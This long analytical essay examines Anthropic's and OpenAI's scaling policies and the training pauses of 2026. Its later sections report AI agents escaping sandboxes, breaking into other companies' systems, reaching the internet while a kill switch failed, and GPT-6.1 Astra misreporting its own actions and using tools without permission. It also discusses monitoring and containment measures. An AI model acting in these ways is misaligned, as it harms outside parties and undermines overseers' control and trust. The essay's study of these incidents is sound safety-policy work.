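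Those people know the job well, so their opinion is evidence. But they work for the company whose obligations depend on the answer, and they may disagree about what full automation means. If a model does most of a junior researcher's work but needs someone to choose its tasks, one person might call it a tool and another a replacement. An outside panel that compared the model's work with new employees' work, without knowing which was which, would reduce the company's influence over the result, though this would not settle what full automation means.

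In response, Anthropic voluntarily did much of what the threshold would have required. When it launched Opus 4.5, it committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that clearly exceeded Opus 4.5's capabilities. These reports assess how likely a model is to cause a catastrophe through its own misaligned actions. Anthropic published the report on Opus 4.6 on the day it announced that the model had not crossed the threshold.

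Anthropic had tried the idea on an earlier model, Opus 4. In a pilot report, Anthropic (2025) assessed the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by that model, using the kind of evidence it expected to need once a model crossed the research threshold. An internal team and METR reviewed the pilot, and Anthropic included their reviews. Anthropic noted that its policy did not yet depend on the report, because Opus 4 was below the threshold.

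The reports are a sensible response to a threshold that nobody can measure well. Anthropic has to explain in them why a model is acceptably safe even if the company has misjudged whether it can replace a researcher, and METR's review gave outsiders a check on the reasoning. But the reports take time. Anthropic stopped collecting evidence for the pilot report on 20 August 2025 and finished it 67 days later, on 26 October. At the pace that defines AI R&D-5, effective compute would have nearly quadrupled in that time. Later reports may go faster, but by the time a careful report has been written and reviewed by outsiders, Anthropic could easily have surpassed the model it describes.

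### Which of these problems a pause would have solved

The cases of 2025 and early 2026 show three ways scaling can get ahead of safety procedures: tests can saturate, safeguards can be unfinished, and a company may not have written the standard that the safeguards must meet. A pause helps more with some of these problems than with others.

Pausing works best when safeguards are unfinished. If Anthropic had reached May 2025 without its classifiers or security controls, delaying the release or stopping training would have kept the danger from growing while engineers finished them, and everyone would have known what had to happen before work resumed. The 2023 promise addressed this situation most directly, but it did not arise with Opus 4 because Anthropic had started work on the safeguards early enough.

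When tests saturate, a pause helps only if testers can use the time to build better ones. With Opus 4, they could have run a larger version of the weapons-planning trial before a more capable model arrived, which would have reduced the uncertainty. More time would have helped less with the research threshold, because people disagreed partly about what counts as replacing a researcher. For both models, Anthropic had an easier option than pausing, which was to take precautions in case the model had reached the threshold. It applied the ASL-3 safeguards to Opus 4 and wrote the sabotage report on Opus 4.6. This approach works as long as the company already knows how to provide the next set of safeguards.

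For ASL-4, Anthropic had not said what those safeguards were. A pause at that point would have given it time to decide, but there would have been no fixed condition for resuming. The company would have had to write the standard while its training was stopped and its competitors kept working, which would have given it a strong incentive to choose one it could meet quickly. Keeping its 2023 promise to define ASL-4 in advance would have settled the standard before any training run depended on it.

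## February 2026 onward: Anthropic withdraws the unilateral promise to pause

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced its policy with one that no longer requires the company to stop scaling when its safeguards are not ready. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had opened by describing the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) omits that sentence, the rules on pausing training, and ASL-4, which Anthropic had never fully defined. The company now uses AI Safety Levels only to describe the safeguards on its existing models.

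Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had said it was becoming hard to rule out that a model could replace an entry-level researcher. It has now dropped that threshold and kept only the higher one, a dramatic acceleration of AI progress. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the Centre for the Governance of AI, points out that Anthropic also no longer commits to making a written case that it has reduced the risks from a model that reaches the lower threshold to an acceptable level.

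### Company plans and industry recommendations

Anthropic now keeps one list of what it plans to do regardless of what other companies do, and another of what it thinks every leading developer should do to keep catastrophic risk low.

| Ability or use | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic technical training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons | Maintain or improve the ASL-3 safeguards | A strong argument that individuals and small teams do not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
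| Helping expert-backed teams make new weapons far worse than past catastrophes | Apply safeguards of ASL-3 strength to more uses, and advise governments on detection and response | The same argument for well-resourced attackers, probably with security that could stop most states |
| Models with enough access and autonomy to sabotage AI development | Describe abilities, monitoring and risk in published reports | A strong argument that the models will not carry out such sabotage |
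| Automating or dramatically accelerating the work of large research teams | Ambitious security research, central logs of all critical AI development, alignment assessments, externally reviewed reports | A strong argument covering top-tier states, the developer's own staff up to the chief executive, and the models' own goals |

In the second and fourth rows, Anthropic recommends security at roughly Level 4 on a scale from the think tank RAND, but does not promise to reach it on its own. It could therefore train a model without the protection it thinks such a model needs. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place, so the weaker commitment affects future models. They also find it unclear whether Anthropic would pause if it could not carry out even its own plan.

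Anthropic publishes its goals for improvement, with target dates, in a Frontier Safety Roadmap. One goal was to develop an in-house method that finds jailbreaks at least as well as the combined efforts of the outsiders it pays to report them. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company built an automated system, compared it with the bounty programmes it ran between April and September, and completed the goal on 6 October, almost three months early.

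That is a substantial result, although Anthropic chose the goal and judged for itself whether it had met it. Other goals were easier. One was only to launch several ambitious security projects. Anthropic had met it by 2 April, and replaced it with more detailed goals for the projects themselves. The bigger difference from 2023 is that Anthropic can keep training models after it misses a Roadmap goal, though it has to say so in public. In 2023, Amodei had said that a missed safety deadline must affect Anthropic's ability to train models.

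### Risk Reports in place of the fourfold trigger

No increase in compute, raw or effective, now triggers an assessment. Anthropic instead schedules a Risk Report every three to six months. In version 3.0, the fourfold figure appears only in the changelog, where Anthropic describes the 2024 revision.

In each report, Anthropic describes how its models could cause a catastrophe, what the tests found, which safeguards it uses and how much risk remains. It also explains why it thinks the benefits justify that risk. A report covers every publicly available model, as well as any model used only by staff that Anthropic determines could pose significant risks beyond those of the public ones. Staff-only models that do large-scale, fully autonomous research are always included.

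Between reports, Anthropic must publish an analysis when it releases a model that it judges significantly more capable than those in the latest report. It must also publish one within 30 days of determining that an internal model qualifies for coverage, but it set no deadline for making that determination.

All of these duties apply to models already in use. The 120-day training run could begin the day after a Risk Report, end at 16 times the effective compute of the last tested model, and finish two months before the next report was due. With a sixfold buffer, the finished model would be at 2.7 times the dangerous level, and the schedule would not have required a test during the run. Anthropic's old six-month deadline had a similar weakness, but the compute trigger would have required an assessment on day 30.

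Anthropic may test such a model anyway. The table of contents of its August *Risk Report* (2026) lists a review process before internal deployment. It also lists the possibility that relevant abilities "might change suddenly with scale" as a limitation of Anthropic's case on misaligned models. That possibility was the main reason for testing at fixed compute intervals in 2023.

In the reports, Anthropic has to assess internal models and admit when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if rivals' models are as dangerous. The fourfold schedule did not require this. Williams and Freund say that no other leading developer explains its decisions to proceed in such a structured way. Critics cited in TuttoTech's *Anthropic ridimensiona la propria politica di sicurezza* (2026) feared that risk could now rise gradually, without any single event that would cause alarm. A report every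 few months can record that rise, but someone still has to decide when the risk is too high.

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make that decision. If they rely heavily on the argument that rivals' models make Anthropic's own contribution small, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. The Trust can therefore veto the report in the cases where competitive pressure is greatest, although it only has to be consulted on changes to the policy itself.

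Outside review is mandatory only when a report both covers a "highly capable" model and omits information that Anthropic has removed and a safety researcher would need to judge the risk. The reviewer, who must have no financial interest in Anthropic, then gets a nearly complete copy and has 30 days to publish comments, including criticism. Reviewers cannot stop a release, and the board and Trust may finish their own review before the outside review is complete.

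### When Anthropic would still delay its work

In an appendix, Anthropic lists three situations involving competitors and promises to delay its work in two of them. Both promises apply to highly capable models, meaning those that could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields such as weapons development or AI. A model that was dangerous only because it helped people make biological weapons would not qualify.

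In one situation, Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic will then delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes its lead is significant.

In the other, Anthropic has strong evidence that *every* competitor that has a highly capable model, or will soon have one, can make a strong argument for safety. In that case, Anthropic promises to match or exceed those competitors' overall risk reduction, and to delay until it does.

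The remaining commitment applies at any level of capability. If a competitor introduces a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything.

Suppose Anthropic is nine months ahead of its nearest competitor when it finds that its next model will be highly capable. It regards a lead of three months or less as no longer significant, and the competitor keeps gaining while Anthropic waits. If *S* is the time needed to build the safeguards, *L* the lead and *m* the smallest significant lead, the longest delay that Anthropic's lead requires is

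$$\min(S,\ L - m)$$

If the safeguards take four months, Anthropic waits four months and is still five months ahead. If they take a year, its obligation to wait ends after six months, before they are ready. In 2023, Anthropic promised to wait as long as the safeguards took.

Now suppose the nearest competitor is two months behind. Anthropic has no significant lead, so whether it must delay depends on its competitors' safeguards. If two of them can make a strong argument for safety and a third cannot, Anthropic does not have to delay, even if its own safeguards are worse than those of the first two. It would have to explain its decision in a Risk Report, and probably get approval from the board and the Trust. If the third company caught up on safety, Anthropic would have to match all three before continuing, however long that took.

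The second case is much closer to today's industry. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei has described the leading American companies as often only a few months apart. Anthropic also concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether one of its conditions applies. Because both conditions require clear or strong evidence, doubt about competitors removes the obligation to delay, whereas under version 2.0 doubt about a model led to stronger safeguards.

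If every developer adopted the matching condition, each could wait for the others to build strong safeguards first. Campos had suggested conditional promises of this kind in 2023, but he also wanted reliable enforcement, which would give each company a reason to expect the others to act.

### Whether a lone pause raises the total risk

Anthropic defends the change as a response to a collective action problem. It argues that society faces the combined risk from all developers. If one pauses to build safeguards while others continue without them, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments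 did not make sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". Anthropic acknowledged that the situation had not yet arisen.

If one company pauses alone, it removes the risk its next model would have added. Total risk rises only if the pause increases the risk from other companies' models by more than that amount. Suppose three competitors each contribute 2 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe and Anthropic's next model would add 1. The pause lowers the total from 7 points to 6, so the competitors' combined risk would have to grow by more than a sixth for total risk to rise. If Anthropic's model would also add 2 points, the competitors' combined risk would have to grow by more than a third.

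The 2023 promise applied only to models for which Anthropic lacked the necessary safeguards. Those models are the most likely to resemble the higher figure, so the argument is weakest in the cases the promise covered.

A pause could have such an effect if customers moved to a less careful supplier, researchers left, or Anthropic lost some influence over regulation and industry standards. All of these depend on how long the pause lasts. Anthropic could keep selling its existing models and studying the new one under tight security during a two-month pause, but after three years it might no longer be a leading developer.

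The argument for avoiding a very long pause is therefore much stronger. In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic says that a company might be unable to reach the highest safety levels alone, and quotes a RAND report's finding that security against the most capable states is "currently not possible". A company that promises to wait for such security may in effect be promising to leave the field. Anthropic could have avoided this by writing an easy ASL-4 standard, but said that would defeat the policy's purpose.

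A pause could also slow competitors. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field". If that is right, a pause by the leader reduces the pressure on the companies behind it. Anthropic partly recognises this by promising to delay when it has a clear lead, but a pause could have a weaker version of the same effect when the leader is only two months ahead.

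The collective action argument also takes competitors' behaviour as given, but the original policy was partly meant to change it. Anthropic had hoped that other companies would copy its rules, and that reaching a dangerous threshold would give it evidence to persuade companies and governments to act together. Anthropic says its example worked, since other developers adopted similar frameworks and lawmakers in California, New York and the EU later required developers to publish such frameworks.

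The thresholds were not persuasive in the same way, because Anthropic's biological tests had not established how dangerous its models were. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and such studies took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they finished. Meanwhile, the US government had shifted its priorities towards competitiveness and growth.

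This explains why Anthropic's evidence failed to move governments, but Anthropic had never tried pausing, which would have been a more forceful signal. Williams and Freund think a pause would have shown credibly that the company took the risks seriously, and might have prompted others to address the collective action problem. They doubt a Risk Report would have the same effect if it found unacceptable risk but justified deployment. They also argued in March that a company with Anthropic's view of the problem should press harder for regulation. In November, Amodei proposed a law under which regulators could block both releases and internal training.

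### From an exception to the starting point

Anthropic had allowed for competitors from the start, first in the 2023 emergency clause and then in the broader 2024 footnote about rivals without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund conclude that the promise had always been conditional in principle. They explain that the 2024 footnote let Anthropic start from strong safeguards and lower them if competitors did not have similar ones. Under version 3.0, Anthropic starts from weaker safeguards and strengthens them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead.

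In 2024, Anthropic could relax its standards only if a competitor had reached the threshold or was close to it. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, objects that Anthropic is now willing to reach dangerous thresholds *first*, even if its own model adds a good deal of risk. He is right about a new biological threshold, or a lead that Anthropic cannot prove, but he slightly overstates the general point, because the lead condition can still hold back a highly capable model.

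### Honesty about a promise the company would not keep

Williams and Freund initially disliked the change but came to see it more favourably. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and thought it could keep the promise and fall behind, keep the promise and use the exception, or drop the promise openly and offer more transparency. They preferred the last option, and thought that using the exception would tempt the company to claim that its own contribution to risk was small.

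They also relay Anthropic's point that the old rules discouraged it from admitting that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could lead to expensive safeguards or a pause. Version 3.0 removes much of that incentive, but if Anthropic is in the lead, calling its own model highly capable can still delay it by months.

Anthropic could instead have promised to pause for a fixed period, such as 60 days. That would have sent the signal that Williams and Freund valued and given testers time to work, without committing Anthropic to wait for safeguards that no company can build alone. Williams and Freund themselves proposed minimum staffing for the Roadmap's goals and board approval before Anthropic deploys models above a certain level. They worried that other companies would cite Anthropic to justify weakening their own policies without producing similar reports.

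Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, defended it at length. Williams and Freund quote him as saying that the biggest change in the new version is the move away from "implied unilateral commitments" to pause. According to thezvi, Karnofsky thinks companies know too little to choose binding commitments well and will regret some of them, as Anthropic did. He also does not believe Anthropic should slow down merely because it cannot prevent the theft of its weights, even for a model that dramatically accelerates AI research. Anthropic's 2023 policy required it to stop training if it could not protect the weights of much less capable models.

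Karnofsky's point about ignorance is a good argument against choosing detailed safeguards years ahead, but a weaker one against promising to stop and think, which requires much less foresight. Sam Bowman of Anthropic gave a more political explanation, also quoted by thezvi. He wrote that the company had misjudged how favourable the environment would be for coordination, and that the new commitments offered more transparency that outsiders could verify.

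Zvi Mowshowitz thanked Anthropic for admitting the change in advance instead of breaking the policy later, but still thought it broke a promise people had relied on. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, agreed. He called the old policy unworkable and thought Anthropic was right to abandon it, but said its employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Some had said they were ready to pause if they could not protect the model weights from state-backed hackers.

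Evan Hubinger's 2023 defence of the policy became part of this dispute. He had told a critic that the conditions under which Anthropic committed to pausing were "very clear". After version 3.0, he maintained that he had only meant that Anthropic had stated its conditions clearly, not that it would never change them. The distinction is accurate, since the board could always amend the policy, but someone deciding whether to work for the company could easily have missed it.

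In a second post under the same title, thezvi called version 3.0 "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". He pointed out that Anthropic presents its recommendations as what is needed to keep the industry safe, so by the company's own account anything less is not enough. In the earlier post, he promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost.

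The argument resumed in October, when Nathan Calvin included the dropped commitments in a list of criticisms of the company. thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reports that Amodei responded by listing costly decisions Anthropic had made for safety or on principle, including delaying a model called Mythos and refusing to sell to companies based in China. These decisions are good evidence that Anthropic will sometimes give up revenue, but weaker evidence that it will keep promises made in advance, because it already knew what it would be giving up when it made each one.

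### Versions 3.1 to 3.4 and "double the rate of progress"

Anthropic revised the policy four times between April and July 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), which took effect on 2 April, states that the company remains free to pause in circumstances its conditions do not cover, and that it would "strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer. Anthropic described this as a clarification, and it is no more than that, since any company is free to pause. The statement might help an employee argue for a pause, but it doesn't specify when Anthropic would pause.

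Version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request an outside review of any Risk Report and required the Trust to approve the reviewers. Version 3.3 narrowed the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. Under the February version, a model crossed the threshold if it could significantly help expert-backed teams. Since May, a model crosses it only if it could replace one of the few hundred or so leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit.

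Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July. A Risk Report now describes the company's models as they stood on a chosen date up to 30 days before publication. A model released the day after that date could go seven months before a full Risk Report covers it, though Anthropic would still have to analyse a significantly more capable model at release. Anthropic now compares new models with every model whose risks it has publicly analysed. Several small, unanalysed improvements therefore add up against the same baseline, which avoids a weakness of the 2024 tests that compared each model with its predecessor.

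Anthropic put most of its drafting effort into the threshold for automated AI research, which determines whether a model is highly capable. In version 3.0, a model crossed it if it could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". This could mean doubling either the pace of AI progress or researchers' productivity, and Anthropic clarified in April that it meant the pace. The difference is large, because twice as much research does not necessarily produce twice as much progress.

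Anthropic illustrates the doubling with effective compute. If raw compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold in a normal year, effective compute grows ninefold. Two such years in one would mean growth of

$$(3 \times 3)^2 = 81$$

At the doubled pace, effective compute would grow ninefold between two Risk Reports published six months apart. The policy again uses a multiple of effective compute, but to explain a threshold rather than to schedule tests.

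Under version 3.4, a model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost. It also crosses the threshold if Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the pace it would otherwise expect, and twice the fastest pace it has seen over at least three generations of models without significant help from AI. Automation must also be a plausible main cause of this faster progress, and the trend must seem likely to bring further acceleration.

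Anthropic explained that the threshold would not be met if AI greatly sped up research but progress slowed for other reasons, leaving the overall pace unchanged. This is reasonable for a threshold meant to detect runaway improvement, but AI might by then be doing most of the company's research, including safety work, without making any model highly capable. Anthropic addresses that danger under its separate threshold for misaligned models in high-stakes settings, which requires reports but no delay.

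On 5 November, METR published an analysis based on Anthropic's internal data and interviews with its staff. It found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Anthropic's threshold is similar, but it measures gains in overall ability against a period without significant help from AI, not against the previous year. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, promised a report within weeks on where the company stood against its policy.

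On 19 November, Techkoll's AI-written brief *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) said, citing the Financial Times, that Anthropic had activated part of the policy. If that part was the research threshold, the promises to delay now apply to an actual model, and Anthropic must decide whether it has a significant lead.

Anthropic's shares began trading the same day. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026), Amodei pledged to pace training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe". He did not mention competitors. In his essay that month, he called a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Both statements go further than version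 3.4, which does not require Anthropic to delay a highly capable model if a careless competitor is two months behind.

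## July to December 2026: pauses made after incidents and security findings

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each paused parts of their training and testing. Most of these pauses lasted between eleven days and several weeks, and most followed incidents in which AI agents got into computer systems without permission. OpenAI also slowed work on GPT-6 Astra after tests suggested that the model might be able to carry out very serious cyberattacks without human help. None of the pauses began because effective compute had grown by a set amount.

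### OpenAI's pauses in July and August

By 20 July, OpenAI had paused limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks, after the model failed in ways that the company's earlier tests did not cover. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the company turned the failures into new tests and began monitoring whole sequences of actions before it restored limited access.

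In a much larger incident made public that month, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped from their sandbox (an isolated environment for running untrusted programs) and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI immediately stopped its most advanced models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It soon restored a restricted way to run code, then decided workload by workload what could resume. cash.ch's *Nach Hacks* reports that agents from Anthropic, Google and Meta had also entered other companies' systems during tests.

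On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet new, stricter security controls and let the rest continue.

Eleven days later, OpenAI disclosed a broader slowdown. It had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, while staff extended monitoring and attacked their own research environments to find weaknesses. Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run was still on hold, and researchers were using smaller runs to check the model's behaviour and the safeguards. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, once new safety and security requirements were in place, but was still holding back some smaller experimental runs on 1 September.

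### What the Critical level required

Under OpenAI's framework, a model is at the Critical level for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached this level. Astra got a perfect score on a public benchmark for exploiting known flaws. Because it might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI also built a test from 20 flaws that came to light more recently, and Astra far outperformed its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In expert-led tests, Astra found unknown flaws in a browser and an operating system and turned them into working attacks.

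OpenAI had promised to "halt further development" at this level until it had specified adequate safeguards. The framework also required extra safeguards during the development of any model that OpenAI forecast would reach the level.

Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow development until the right safeguards were in place, as its framework required, and that this might be the first time a leading developer had promised to slow one of its models because of cyber risks. So a rule set in advance influenced OpenAI's decision. But OpenAI did not halt all work on Astra, and the framework update it had planned for this level was still unfinished on 18 August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

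OpenAI could reply that the controls of 7 August were the missing standard and that it had paused whatever fell short of them. This reading is possible, because the framework doesn't say where the company must publish the standard. But OpenAI had reached its conclusion about Astra only the night before, so it would have settled the standard at about the same time as it discovered that it needed one. Anthropic's 2023 promise to define ASL-4 early was meant to avoid this situation.

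The rule also left most practical decisions open, so people at OpenAI decided at the time which workloads to stop, for how long, and what would allow them to restart. The two-week pause covered more than Astra. OpenAI attributed it to the Hugging Face incident in one post and to both the incident and Astra's test results in another.

On paper, OpenAI's leadership decides on the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees those decisions. The advocacy group Not For Private Gain (2026) wrote that the committee supposedly has an effective right to approve the company's actions and can halt a release. It called the July incident the most significant test of that arrangement. OpenAI's three announcements between 7 August and 1 September do not mention the committee.

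OpenAI decided on 1 September that its safeguards were good enough to release Astra, with the most advanced cyber abilities limited at first to a group of testers. The safeguards had to cover both malicious users and harmful actions the model took on its own, which were also a risk during development. On OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around its protections, Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden requests, compared with 59 percent for Sol. Other safeguards still had to catch the roughly one request in twelve that Astra did not refuse.

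### The eleven-day pause in September

On 20 September, a research model in training got stuck on a search task, exploited a gap in the network's filters and used a public chatbot. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, as well as their other uses that involved tools. It resumed on 1 October with stronger controls, according to Infobae's *OpenAI dejará de entrenar su IA con acceso a internet* (2026). ChatGPT and the company's other public services remained available throughout.

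OpenAI did not intend to restart the affected run. 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) reports that the company would begin a new one with more measures against such behaviour, although the old run's reward system had already penalised escapes. OpenAI also said that it might need further temporary pauses as its models became more capable.

The monitoring worked much better than the means of stopping the run. It detected the activity within 15 minutes and alerted human reviewers about three minutes later. But the run continued for about two and a half hours, according to an internal report that Infobae cites second-hand. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) mentions the failure of the "kill switch" in its headline.

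In August, OpenAI had set a rule that staff should pause an activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that a highest-priority alert about it was false. If the September alert belonged in that category, the run should have stopped about 45 minutes after the activity began. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI later built a control that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The control is part of the computing infrastructure, so research teams no longer have to build their own.

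Before resuming, OpenAI had its own models try to reach the internet, cross an internal security boundary or communicate with agents they were meant to be isolated from. The models escaped their virtual machines. They also found routes to the internet through internal services that OpenAI had left running after the July incident, so the August pause had ended with serious security gaps unfixed.

The models found far fewer new flaws as the campaign went on. That was a sensible reason to resume, but it shows only that these models were running out of flaws they could find. OpenAI warned that more capable models might find others. A developer would therefore have to repeat the campaign each time it trained a substantially stronger model, and could use growth in effective compute to decide when.

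OpenAI also stopped giving models live internet access during this kind of training and built a stored copy of web content for them to use. On 23 October, the outside organisations METR and Redwood Research said they had identified several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system, according to UA.News' *OpenAI resumes AI training without internet access*. Training had resumed three weeks earlier.

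### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September, OpenAI also cancelled the release of Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a Wall Street Journal interview with the company's head of safety systems, who said that the new model had become less honest about what it had and had not done, and worse about going ahead with tasks without permission, sometimes using outside tools and services when this might be unsafe.

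This decision concerned deployment. OpenAI said the model was not among those whose training it had paused that month, and hoped to use the same base model for further reinforcement learning. Altman described the cancellation as part of the normal course of business, since the model would not have been good for users. The cancellation shows that a bad test result could stop a release, but it was an easier case than the one the 2023 pause rule addressed, because safety and product quality both favored cancelling.

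### Anthropic's pauses

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents, after an outside tester's environment was accidentally left connected to the internet. The UK AI Security Institute reported another incident five days later. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused outside cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models and had briefly paused its own.

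Both had resumed by 31 August. Anthropic had moved its high-risk tests to stronger sandboxes and added an automatic monitor that blocks escape attempts, ends the task and alerts a person. It had also asked outside testers to commit to new practices, including checking before each evaluation that the environment was sealed.

While the tests are suspended, a developer knows less about what its models can do, and if training continues, a capability can grow unobserved. The designers of the 2023 scheme had worried that tests would be late or weak, but had not planned for tests that were too dangerous to run.

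Anthropic also paused higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. An environment is a set of tasks, tools and scoring rules that a model practises with. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company wanted time to introduce real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes. Most of the training had resumed by the end of August, but some environments still needed a manual review or a better monitor.

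The company had already paused some work in April, when it froze changes to its production environments for about a month because flawed ones were arriving faster than staff could check them. It flagged more than 10 percent of the environments in use and reinstated them only after repairs. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and each team had to meet strict exit criteria before returning to its old job. People could check these conditions for resuming work, but Anthropic wrote them and judged for itself whether the teams had met them.

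An experiment supports the decision to concentrate on the environments. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, this model tried to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems, while the original model and several released ones misbehaved less. But Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed environments as false alarms, a kind of error that critics of the 2023 policy had worried about.

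On 30 November, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve the security of its weights and the quality of its alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that the company acted "proactively" and not because of any incident. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on advancing its models to projects such as alignment, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

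A delay before training begins has an advantage over the other pauses because it leaves no half-trained model to protect. Amodei presented the delay as a choice and attributed it to a higher standard the company had recently adopted for its next generation of models.

### How the pauses compare with the 2023 design

| Work that stopped | Trigger | Length | What had to change before work resumed |
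|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Astra work below the new security bar | Test results on Astra | Varied by workload | Each workload had to meet the new controls |
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on models intended for release | Hugging Face incident and Astra's results | Two weeks | Stronger isolation and wider monitoring |
| OpenAI: largest planned reinforcement-learning run | The same | Until 28 August | New safety and security requirements |
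| OpenAI: training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models | A model in training reached the internet | Eleven days | Repairs, stronger controls and training offline |
| Anthropic: outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models | Incidents during tests | Over by 31 August | Testers' commitment to new practices |
| Anthropic: higher-risk training environments | The same | Several weeks, longer for some | Real-time monitoring or manual review |
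| Anthropic: pretraining of its next model | A decision to raise standards | At least six weeks | Better security and alignment |

OpenAI had dropped its test at every doubling of compute in 2025, and Anthropic had dropped its fourfold trigger in February, so no compute interval remained that could trigger a pause. The Astra case comes closest to the old idea, because developers tested an unreleased model for a dangerous ability and then held back some work. But it had no safety buffer, since OpenAI's first public warning was that Astra might already have reached the dangerous level.

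A test at every fourfold increase might have given earlier notice of Astra's cyber abilities. It would have been much less useful for the other incidents, which depended on what the models were inclined to do and on faults in the sandboxes. OpenAI built a test in which a model could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its task. Sol attempted an attack in 56 percent of runs and Astra in none, although Astra was the more capable model. GPT-6.1 Astra was then more deceptive than its predecessor. If misbehaviour can fall sharply in one generation and rise in the next, there is no single level of compute at which it becomes dangerous, and a buffer measured in compute has no clear meaning.

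Frequent testing is also not enough if the tests measure the wrong things. Anthropic conceded that its checks before release had not shown misalignment as severe as the incidents revealed. It has since added tests for this behaviour, including a faulty security exercise that a model can solve only by going outside its permitted scope.

The developers did introduce some new rules for stopping, but on a much shorter timescale. The 2023 scheme could tolerate a slow shutdown because a training run's effective compute barely changes in two and a half hours, but an agent with internet access can do a great deal of damage in that time.

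### What stopping cost

The pauses show that a leading developer can stop part of its research within days and start again a few weeks later. Both companies kept selling their existing models, as Anthropic had planned in 2023 to do during a pause. They did not have to withdraw a product or go without revenue for months, and neither pause in reinforcement learning lasted long enough to show whether they would.

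OpenAI said the stronger security had been very expensive and had delayed its research, and that monitoring alone added about 20 percent to the compute used for the inference it covered. It later said the September pause had put it at a real competitive disadvantage, but did not quantify it.

The lost time can be roughly expressed as growth in effective compute. If effective compute grows about 12-fold a year, as Anthropic's historical figures imply when post-training is excluded, it grows by 8 percent in eleven days and by a third in six weeks. Six weeks is about a fifth of the time needed for a fourfold increase. It would also have been long enough for the comprehensive assessment, which Anthropic hoped in 2024 to finish within about a month.

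Amodei called six weeks very substantial in such a close race. A delay of that length would use up nearly half of a three-month lead. Anthropic's delay is therefore better evidence of willingness to give something up than a pause forced by a broken sandbox. The delay also weakens the company's February argument that pausing alone makes little sense, at least for pauses of this length. The August pauses are a poorer test of that argument because the two companies slowed down at about the same time.

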